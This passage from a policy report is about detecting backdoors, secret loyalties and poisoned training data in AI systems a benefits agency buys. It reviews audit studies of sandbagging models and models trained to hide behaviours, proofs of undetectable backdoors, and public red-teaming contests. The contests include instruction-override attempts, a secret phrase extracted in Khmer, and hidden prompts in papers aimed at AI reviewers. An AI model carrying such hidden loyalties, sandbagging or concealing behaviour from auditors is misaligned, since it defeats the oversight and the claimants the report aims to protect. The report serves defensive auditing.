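A backdoor is hard to find because it stays dormant until its cue appears. A *secret loyalty* is a lasting tendency to advance the interests of one person or organization while appearing to work normally. It needs no fixed cue, because the system works out for itself when it can help. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat, since such a system might also adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. They judged that models at the time were not capable enough for this, but that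 later ones might soon be.

At the benefits agency, a broad bias might make the system harsher on everyone who mentions a trade union. A backdoor might make it pay any claim that contains a certain phrase. A system with a secret loyalty to one advice firm might find plausible reasons to approve claims from that firm's clients, whatever wording they used.

### Why random tests miss the cue

Suppose that the cue is one of a billion possible phrases, and that each test contains one phrase chosen at random. The chance that a million tests include the cue is

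1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 billion tests. Real cues can be even rarer. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of three unusual words as cues. If an attacker picks three words from a list of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a million random tests have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one.

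Even a test that includes the cue may not reveal it. The agency's system gets 5% of ordinary claims wrong, so a million tests would produce about 50,000 ordinary mistakes, and one planted mistake would be easy to overlook among them. The cue can also be a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a phrase, as it was for some of the backdoors that Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*.

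Letting a model write freely and looking for hidden behaviour in its output also works poorly. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, starts this way because models tend to memorize the examples that planted a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of that first step on a model with a backdoor for people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it.

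The full scanner also examines the model's internal workings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working cue in most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, without being given the cue or the behaviour. It works mainly on fixed cues and may miss ones that depend on context.

Auditors can also watch for a backdoor becoming active, without having to find the cue that triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes *linear probes*, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal signals. Given one case where a test model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the probes correctly distinguished the two more than 99% of the time. An attacker who knew about a probe might be able to train a backdoor that evades it. The agency can use these methods only if its supplier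 gives it, or an auditor, access to the model's internals.

### Poisoned training data and insiders

An attacker outside the supplier can also plant hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant backdoors in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety limits.

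Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne consider a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker needs a thousand times as much poisoned text, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003% of the training data.

Outsiders trying to plant hidden behaviour cannot control which of their documents a developer uses. An insider who works on the smaller datasets for later stages of training has a better chance of succeeding, because they can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Senior executives may be the hardest to stop, since they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

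Inspecting the training data may not expose the attack. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiment, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Other researchers have planted backdoors using data that contained neither the cue that activates the backdoor nor the resulting behaviour. The model inferred both from related examples.

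### Blind audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but methods that read its internal signals could recover the objective.

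Auditors did much worse in a later exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find models that deliberately perform below their ability. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not deliberately underperform but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models.

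In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal signals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples. They found the underperformer they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

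Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperformers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked better as a remedy than as a test. The exercise involved only one team of auditors and tested for hidden underperformance rather than favoritism, so it doesn't give a general success rate. But it shows why an audit should include clean models, since an auditor who finds every system suspicious doesn't help the agency choose between suppliers.

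Lamerton and Roger came closer to the agency's problem by training models to favor one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of such conversations, but in no more than 1% when the views would have helped someone else. The researchers then made 150 attempts to expose each model at each of several levels of knowledge, using five prompting techniques:

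| What the auditors knew | Highest success rate of any technique |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty | 0% |
| The kind of conversation that set it off, but not whom it favored | 0% |
| Whom it favored, but not what set it off | 17% |

With only 30 attempts per technique, a 0% result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%. Even so, knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the cue. An agency could therefore start by listing who would gain from corrupt decisions, such as particular advice firms, and test claims linked to each.

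A search for hidden loyalty would need to run the same tests on suspected names and on similar names that nobody suspects. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the cue, it elicited behaviour that looked loyal in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main trained models. But it elicited the same behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training. The list of names and cues also has to be short, because testing 50 possible beneficiaries with 40 possible cues, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 40,000 conversations.

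Screening the training data did better. An AI model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for suspicious content. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the top three was. These numbers are tiny, and the poisoned examples showed the behaviour openly, unlike those in *Phantom Transfer*. Still, one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation, so the agency should ask for access to the data as well as the model.

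AI systems now conduct such audits themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses. When the agent could only converse with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. The best tool tested raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue.

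These scores probably overstate how well the agent finds hidden behaviour, because some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, showed up in ordinary conversation. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the scores do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. The average success rate across all the tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

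One of the 14 behaviours was favoritism, where the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by conversing with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of two of the models. The agency could likewise have a suspect system write sample claims and check whether any company name or odd phrase keeps appearing.

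### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better auditing cannot find every planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious supplier can plant some backdoors that no practical test will detect. In their example, a bank buys a model that decides whether to approve loans. The supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

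Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ one with a backdoor. A test T examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges that the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time,

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| is negligible

This means that the test accuses the corrupted model almost exactly as often as the honest one.

The 2022 paper proves this in two settings. In one, the tester can submit cases to a classifier of any kind but cannot look inside it. The model approves an altered case only if the case's small details contain a valid *digital signature*, a code that nobody can forge without the secret key. If secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online security relies on, a tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one case where the corrupted model and the original differ. Seeing altered cases does not help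 the tester create new ones, and further training may not remove the backdoor.

In the other setting, the tester has the complete model and its training data, but the proof covers only particular methods for training fairly simple models. The supplier follows the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers that method uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are too hard to solve in practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks.

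The theorem means that no amount of testing from outside can certify an untrusted supplier's model as clean. It does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has planted one of this kind in a commercial system. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier used them. This would make training more expensive, and would help little when the agency is paying the supplier to decide how to train the model.

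Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach the model that rule, a defender can repeat the training on other labeled examples and learn it too. Let ε₁ be the share of cued cases where the backdoor fails to work, and ε₀ the share of other cases where it goes off by mistake. Then

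chance that the reconstructed rule is wrong ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

If neither error rate exceeds 2%, the reconstruction is wrong on at most 2% of cases. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used, including some that contain the cue. An agency would normally have examples with the cue only after discovering the fraud. It could then use the reconstructed rule to search past claims for others that exploited the same backdoor.

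### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without checking for germs, and in their 2024 paper Goldwasser and colleagues show that a similar approach can work on some models. The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add 20 and 30, a user picks a random number, say 47, and asks the program for three results:

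20 + 47 = 67
30 − 47 = 83
67 + 83 = 50

All three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted only the sum 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for it directly.

This works on an AI model only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being nearly proportional to the inputs. A payment that depends on income might follow such a pattern, but an agency that knows the exact formula can calculate the payment with an ordinary program. A decision about whether a doctor's letter proves a disability is unlikely to follow one.

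Researchers have had some success with language models, though without a mathematical guarantee. Iwahana and colleagues add a backdoor with a known cue to a model they have received, then train the model to ignore that cue. Because backdoors with the same purpose cause similar changes inside a model, this training also weakens unknown backdoors with that purpose. In tests on three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the success rate of the unknown backdoors fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor is for, and the researchers did not test the method against attackers who had prepared for it.

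Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor from a model can disable some others but not all. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. An agency that tries such a cleanup must also repeat its accuracy and bias tests, because the removal changes the model.

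As a cheaper precaution, the agency can change the claim instead of the model. An ordinary program can put addresses, dates and amounts into a standard form before any AI system reads them, which would remove a cue such as an unusual abbreviation. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyze a related defense that adds random noise to each case. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and a supplier who knows about the noise can design an attack that works despite it.

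### Buying from several providers

Since no test can rule out a planted behaviour, the agency may want to avoid depending on any one supplier. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They worry that the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later models and eventually to military systems. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have its employees use each company's AI to check the others' work.

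Suppose that 200 invalid claims a year contain a cue that makes a corrupted system approve them. Three systems decide by majority, and clean systems have the same 5% error rate and correlation of 0.4 as before:

| Who has the backdoor | Cued claims paid | What the votes show |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's only system | 200 | There is no vote |
| One of three systems | About 16 | The corrupted system is outvoted on about 184 |
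| Two of three systems | 200 | The clean system is outvoted on about 190 |
| All three systems | 200 | Every vote is unanimous |

If one system is corrupted, the panel still blocks most of the fraud, but the agency may not notice the attempt. Each system is already outvoted on about 2,850 ordinary claims a year, so 184 more would be an increase of only about 6%. Someone therefore has to check whether the claims on which one system disagrees with all the others have anything in common, such as the same adviser. The agency can also reword one of those claims and resubmit it. If the system now agrees with the others, the original wording may have contained a cue.

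Two corrupted systems defeat the panel and make the clean one look faulty. Both can be corrupted without a conspiracy, because several developers may collect the same poisoned documents from the internet. The systems may also share a base model, or one may have picked up a hidden trait from another's output. An intelligence service could also place people at two companies or bribe a contractor that works for both.

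A capable system with a secret loyalty would be harder to catch than one with a backdoor, because it could limit its favors to doubtful claims from one firm's clients, where it would seldom be outvoted. The other two systems disagree on about 5,700 claims a year, and under majority rule the disloyal system would decide all of those. Sending split votes to human reviewers would remove much of that influence.

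Using several providers also takes more work to audit. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 person-hours each. At that rate, auditing three systems would take 144 person-hours, and the agency would have to repeat the work after major updates.

The extra systems may also be weaker than the best one. In the earlier example, a panel with two weaker members made at least 1,000 more mistakes a year than its best system alone. That is a lot of extra mistakes to accept in order to block fewer than 200 planted ones that may not exist. The agency could instead let the best system decide, and send cases to a person when a second provider's system disagrees with it.

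Every added provider gives attackers more employees to bribe and more computers to break into. Dividing the claims among three providers, instead of having all three vote on each claim, does not reduce the expected harm. If each provider has the same chance of being corrupt, corruption somewhere is about three times as likely but affects a third as many claims.

Researchers at Forethought want governments to buy military AI from several providers so that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. But they note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a divided force could still be vulnerable if one provider supplied a large enough part of it.

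Using several providers also doesn't protect against an insider at the agency itself. A director could order every supplier to add the same secret instruction, or have someone alter the voting program. Forethought has a similar worry about heads of state who demand that government systems obey them personally. The agency should therefore require at least two people to approve any change to the shared instructions or the voting program, and keep a record of each change that none of them can alter.

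## Letting outsiders test the system

Auditors look where their contract tells them to, and the agency or its supplier usually chooses them. Public testing brings in people whom neither has chosen, including some whom a wrong decision would hurt. An agency can open its system to them in several ways, and can combine them:

| What the agency offers | What testers can find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
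| Published code or model | Design mistakes, including ones that only an insider could exploit | Anyone can search a published model for tricks, in private and without limit |
| A test copy that anyone can run | Unequal treatment, misread rules and wordings that change a decision | Applicants can rehearse their claims |
| Deep access for named researchers | Flaws that show up only in internal signals or confidential records | The agency decides who gets to look |
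| Standing rewards for reported flaws | Flaws that take months to find, or that arrive with an update | Staff have to read many worthless reports |
| A timed public contest | Whether many people can break the system in a few weeks, and whether staff notice | Testers are short of time and must obey rules that attackers ignore |

The agency can publish the specification, the instructions it gives each system and the voting program, as well as the code, which reveals little about how a language model behaves. Without running any software, an outside benefits lawyer who read Michigan's fraud rules could have objected to the averaging of income.

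### Legal protection for testers

Testing someone else's system can look like a crime, so testers need written permission before they start. Swiss Post, the national postal service, pays for reports of flaws in its internet voting system and treats any test that follows its rules as authorized access under Swiss criminal law. If a third party takes legal action against a tester who followed the rules, Swiss Post promises to tell the authorities that the tester did so. But it cannot stop the legal action, so an agency should also get matching permission from its model suppliers and cloud host.

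Permission written for ordinary security research may not cover AI. HackerOne, which runs reward programs for other organizations, has published separate terms for good-faith AI research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that AI testing often involves methods and results that do not fit the older terms. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, American researchers also hope the copyright review that opens in October 2027 will exempt them from the rules against bypassing digital locks.

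Many AI companies have not said which AI problems outside testers can report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of companies specified these problems and 44% did not mention AI. Another 39% dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive reports.

A tester who sends an invented claim to the benefits agency's live system may be committing fraud. The agency should therefore issue fictitious identities for testing and promise that taking part will not affect testers' own benefits.

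### The Washington trial of 2010

In 2010, Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. Officials published the source code, held a mock election and invited anyone to attack it. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a University of Michigan team gained almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours, changed every vote and uncovered nearly every secret ballot.

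The team got in through a mistake in a single line of code, which they found after a few hours of reading. When a voter uploaded a ballot, the server copied part of the file's name into a command that encrypted the file. The programmers had put the name in double quotation marks, and the server still ran any command inside them, which single quotation marks would have prevented. The team could therefore run commands on the server by uploading ballots with specially written names.

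The trial tested the officials as well as the software. The team made the final page play the University of Michigan's fight song, but officials responded only about 36 hours later, after someone on a mailing list asked what the tune was. Their intrusion detector missed the attack because it could not read encrypted traffic. The test server also held a 937-page file of real voters' log-in details, which an intruder could have used to vote in their names a few days later. The city abandoned online ballot return for that election.

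This success depended on one capable team. The server's logs recorded only a handful of other attempts, all simple. Wolchok and colleagues suggest that unclear legal protection and only three days' notice of the start date kept people away. Officials had planned to end the test three days before real voting began, which would have left little time to evaluate or fix anything.

Some observers thought having the source code gave the team an unrealistic advantage. Wolchok and colleagues reply that a determined attacker could get the code from a dishonest insider or by hacking a developer's computer. Researchers cannot bribe insiders or hack developers, so a test without the code would make the system look safer than it is.

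### What the Swiss found by reading the code

Swiss law required a new voting system to pass certification, which included a professional intrusion test, and required its operator to publish the source code. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the authorities added a public test so that many more people would examine the system. Swiss Post published its code on February 7, 2019 and ran the contest from February 25 to March 24. About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) gives the results at the end of the contest:

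| | Attacks on the running system | Reviews of the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 173 | 84 |
| Reports accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical flaws | 0 | 3 |

Nobody broke into the ballot box, but the code reviews undermined the system's central promise that auditors could detect altered votes. Before counting, a series of servers shuffled the encrypted votes to separate them from the voters' names. Each server had to prove mathematically that it had not replaced any votes. Haines, Lewis and colleagues showed in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the software never checked how certain numbers used in the proof had been chosen. A dishonest server could choose numbers that let it replace votes and still produce a proof that passed.

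An outsider attacking the website would have been unlikely to discover this flaw, because exploiting it requires control of one of the system's own servers. The Swiss Federal Chancellery acknowledges that the contest rules also forbade some attacks that posed a relevant risk, because the authorities thought they could control those risks better in other ways.

Haines and colleagues worked outside the official terms of access. Those terms barred anyone from publishing a flaw until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it, so each new message could restart the wait. The researchers used copies of the code circulating online, then agreed on a publication schedule with Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery.

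One of the weaknesses they found was also in an older version that four cantons had used since 2016, and another was in a system used for a state election in New South Wales, Australia. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because the error in the older version would have produced invalid votes that showed up at the count. It still withdrew its voting system from the vote of May 19, 2019.

Since 2021, Swiss Post has kept its e-voting code and documentation public and paid year-round for reports of flaws. Its *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system* lists six high-severity findings between February 2021 and December 2024, with the status of each fix. Outside researchers reported five of them, earning rewards of €7,500 to €40,000. The sixth came from a government-commissioned review by named experts, including three of the researchers behind the 2019 findings.

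The yearly intrusion tests have found less. The 2024 test, for example, produced one finding, which did not affect security. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports that in July 2026 testers attacked an identical copy of the system and submitted 85 reports, of which Swiss Post confirmed six. The most serious flaw could have affected the availability of the voting server, but not the votes. Swiss Post had given 20 selected testers deeper access that year, and the number of internet addresses that connected had doubled since 2025 to 5,479. Either change could explain the additional findings.

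This testing has been fairly cheap. Swiss Post paid about €246,000 in rewards between the start of the program and the 2026 test, and about 38,000 francs for that test. Reading the reports also takes work. *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists 84 that Swiss Post rejected because they described no flaw or nobody could reproduce the problem.

### Public tests of AI

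By 2021, support had grown for paying outsiders to find bias as well as security flaws. That August, Twitter released its model for cropping users' photographs, along with the cropping code, and offered prizes for finding harms in the model. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says the hardest part was writing a scoring guide that could compare very different harms.

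The winner altered faces and showed that the model tended to favor slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Other entrants found that it rarely focused on people with white hair and that it favored English over Arabic script. These findings went well beyond race and gender, the usual focus of discussions of AI bias. The bounty did not cause Twitter to phase out automatic cropping, which it had begun doing in May after its own study, but the company planned to use the scoring guide in its internal risk reviews.

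AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objects that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anybody could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. Twitter had not opened the systems that ordered timelines or matched users with advertisements. The prizes totaled only $7,000.

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of submitted attempts to make a model get math wrong, 45% of attempts to get false legal information, and 20% of attempts to make a model excuse abuses such as forced child labor. Contestants chose which attempts to submit, so these rates do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

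Telling a model to ignore its instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false assumption worked much better. When asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, one chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. An honest claimant can make the same kind of error, for instance by calling a loan "income", so the agency should test whether its systems accept such statements without checking them.

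The largest contest of 2025 tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The company Gray Swan ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute and counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models between March 8 and April 6 (Gray Swan, 2025). Contestants tried to trigger 44 harmful behaviours, succeeded about 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking, so a developer's reputation could not influence their choice of target.

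A Singaporean event in 2026 found a weakness that tests in English would have missed. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that extracting a secret phrase from a model took just over an hour and 58 techniques in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. This is a single comparison, but it is a good reason for the benefits agency to recruit testers who speak its claimants' languages.

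Organizers of these AI events have published much more about the flaws testers found than about how developers fixed them. An agency that holds such an event should publish the status of each confirmed flaw, as Swiss Post does.

### Rehearsing a case until it wins

Volokh raised the main objection to open testing. If anyone can run an AI judge, a litigant can try thousands of versions of a case and submit the one that does best. Wealthy litigants already rehearse before mock juries, but software would make rehearsal far cheaper and more thorough.

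Suppose that a benefits system scores each claim and pays those that reach 60. An invalid claim scores 50 on average, and rewording it moves the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an adviser who tries many versions can expect these results:

| Versions tried | Average score of the best version | Chance that at least one reaches 60 |
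|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 21% |
| 100 | 62.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | Over 99.9% |

The facts of the claim are the same in every version. A real adviser could do better by building on the versions that scored well.

People already tailor their writing to AI evaluators when they have something to gain. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online. Some authors had used white text or tiny type to tell AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Nothing suggests that they tested thousands of versions, but a public copy of the reviewing system would have let them check which instructions worked.

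Closing the test copy protects the agency against newcomers but leaves large advisers with an advantage. A firm that submits 500 claims a year can learn from the real decisions which wordings succeed, while a person who claims once learns nothing useful. Closing the copy also prevents honest claimants from discovering that the system misreads a valid claim. The agency's best course is to make rehearsal harder without shutting out the people who look for flaws.

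### What the remedies cost honest testers

Limiting the number of tests is the simplest remedy. In the example above, an adviser limited to ten tries has a 21% chance of success instead of near certainty. But a limit of 20 tests a day would slow an advocacy group more than a dishonest adviser. The matched-case test for bias described earlier needed about 780 pairs, or 1,560 runs, which would take one account 78 days. An adviser with the log-in details of 50 clients could run 1,000 tests a day.

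The agency could give registered researchers a larger allowance, though it would then have to decide who counts as a researcher. It should also let them automate their tests. Swiss Post asks testers not to use automated tools, which makes sense for a voting website that must stay online, but nobody can reasonably enter 1,560 claims by hand.

Coarser results can help more than limits do. Suppose an adviser has 20 phrases to choose from. Ten would each add a point to the score of 50, and ten would each subtract one. If the test copy shows scores, the adviser can try each phrase alone, keep the ten that help and reach 60, the score needed for payment, on the 21st test. If it shows only "pay" or "refuse", the first 20 tests all end in refusal, and the adviser can't tell which phrases help. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations reaches 60, so a guess is almost certain to fail. The protection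 is weaker when many combinations work, as in the earlier example, where the adviser needs only one "pay".

Withholding scores also deprives honest testers of information. If rewording moves scores as much as before, testers who can see scores need about 100 matched pairs to detect a steady two-point gap between two groups. With decisions alone they would need many more, because in most pairs both versions fall on the same side of the pass mark. The agency could show the public only decisions and give scores to researchers who agree not to share them with applicants.

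Delaying results makes it slower to build on earlier tries. If the test copy returns answers once a week, the adviser with 20 phrases needs two weeks instead of a few minutes. The delay stops only applicants with a close deadline and slows honest testers just as much.

Another approach is to keep the test cases secret. Outsiders propose a test, such as changing the claimant's first language, and an independent body runs it on the secret cases. The body publishes totals but not individual answers, so applicants learn nothing they can copy and suppliers cannot tune their systems to the test. However, the outsiders have to trust the body and cannot examine a strange result for themselves.

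The agency could also let outsiders test a different copy of the system, perhaps one trained on the same records with new random choices. Mistakes that come from the records would probably appear in both, so testers could still find many learned biases. Tricks that depend on a quirk of the copy's training would be less likely to work on the live system. But testers would miss any harmful quirk that only the live system has, and a dishonest agency could make the copy fairer than the original. Named researchers would need to run the same cases on both and publish how often the decisions differ.

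With a panel, the agency can compromise by opening one system to public testing and keeping the other two closed. An adviser can refine a claim until the open system approves it, but still needs approval from at least one closed system. If the refined wording has no special effect on the closed systems, each has a 2.3% chance of approving the claim, and the adviser succeeds about 4.5% of the time. If the wording works on each closed system 30% of the time, independently, the success rate rises to 51%. The agency therefore has to measure how often such wording transfers before relying on this arrangement. Public testers also see only one of the three systems, so they cannot tell how often the systems fail together.

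Whichever remedies it chooses, the agency can keep a record of claims run on the test copy and compare new claims against it. A close match should lead to a human review, never to an automatic refusal, because honest people also try out their claims before filing. The agency must tell testers about the record in advance, and some will stay away because of it.

### Handling the reports

Finding a flaw does little good if the report goes to the wrong place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most asked only for a name to identify the model. Developers also need its version and how the tester reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Only two forms asked whether the tester had already made the flaw public, information that helps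 staff decide which reports to handle first.

Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. People reporting a flaw first state whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material may be illegal, so the system directs people reporting it to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear.

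The benefits agency could use a similar form that accepts "I don't know" as an answer, because most people who encounter a flaw will be claimants, who cannot name the model used in their case. The form should accept a plain account of what happened and a claim number, and let people report anonymously if they are afraid of losing benefits. People who only want a decision changed need a clear route to an appeal, or their cases will wait among the flaw reports.

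A flaw in one system may also affect others, as when a weakness in the Swiss system was also found in New South Wales. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports of flaws with competitors. In 2025, Longpre and others had proposed a coordination center to pass such reports to those affected. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, endorse this plan and describe how it would work. Each report would carry tags, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. The proposal also includes a standard report form, rules for testers and legal protection for testers who follow them.

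FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, turns each submission into a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. The system does not store the reports, so it does not create a central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

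The agency needs its own list of who else should hear about a flaw. If a phrase misleads one model on its panel, the agency should tell that model's supplier and other agencies that use the same base model. Contracts should forbid suppliers from keeping such reports secret from their other public customers.

Deadlines have to balance repair time against the harm done while people wait. The agency decides about 12,300 claims in 45 days. If a flaw wrongly refuses 1% of them, about 123 people lose money before a 45-day embargo ends. The agency should therefore act before the flaw is fully repaired, for instance by sending the affected type of claim to human reviewers. The deadline should run from the first report, so that further correspondence cannot extend it.

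The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets shorter deadlines. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to report certain flaws and incidents in their products to the authorities. *Policy Pulse* summarizes the timetable as an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days. These deadlines don't cover publication, and unequal treatment is not in itself a security flaw, so an agency should set its own deadlines for bias reports.

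When the deadline arrives, the agency should publish what went wrong, whom it affected and what has changed, and credit the reporter unless they prefer to stay anonymous. It can hold back the exact wording of a working trick until every known operator has fixed the flaw. It should also search past decisions for claims the flaw affected, decide them again and write to the claimants, many of whom will not know that their claims were wrongly refused.

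## Judging what clean results prove and when to test again

A test that finds no failures still limits how common they can be. Suppose that the benefits agency wants to know how often its panel falsely accuses a claimant of fraud. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. When n is large, that value is about 3/n, so the limit after 300 clean tests is about 1%. To show that the panel makes false accusations on fewer than one claim in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 clean tests. Even then, there could be up to ten false accusations a year among its 100,000 claims.

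Experts have to confirm that each test came out right. At half an hour each, checking 30,000 tests takes 15,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. A single failure increases the number of tests needed. According to *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004), 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one case in 1,000 requires 4,603 tests if all of them are clean, but 6,635 clean tests if one other test fails.

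A clean run is also weaker evidence about the near future than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By that reasoning, after 30,000 clean tests, the agency would have even odds of getting through its next 30,000 claims, less than four months' work, without a false accusation.

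### Where the 3/n rule fails

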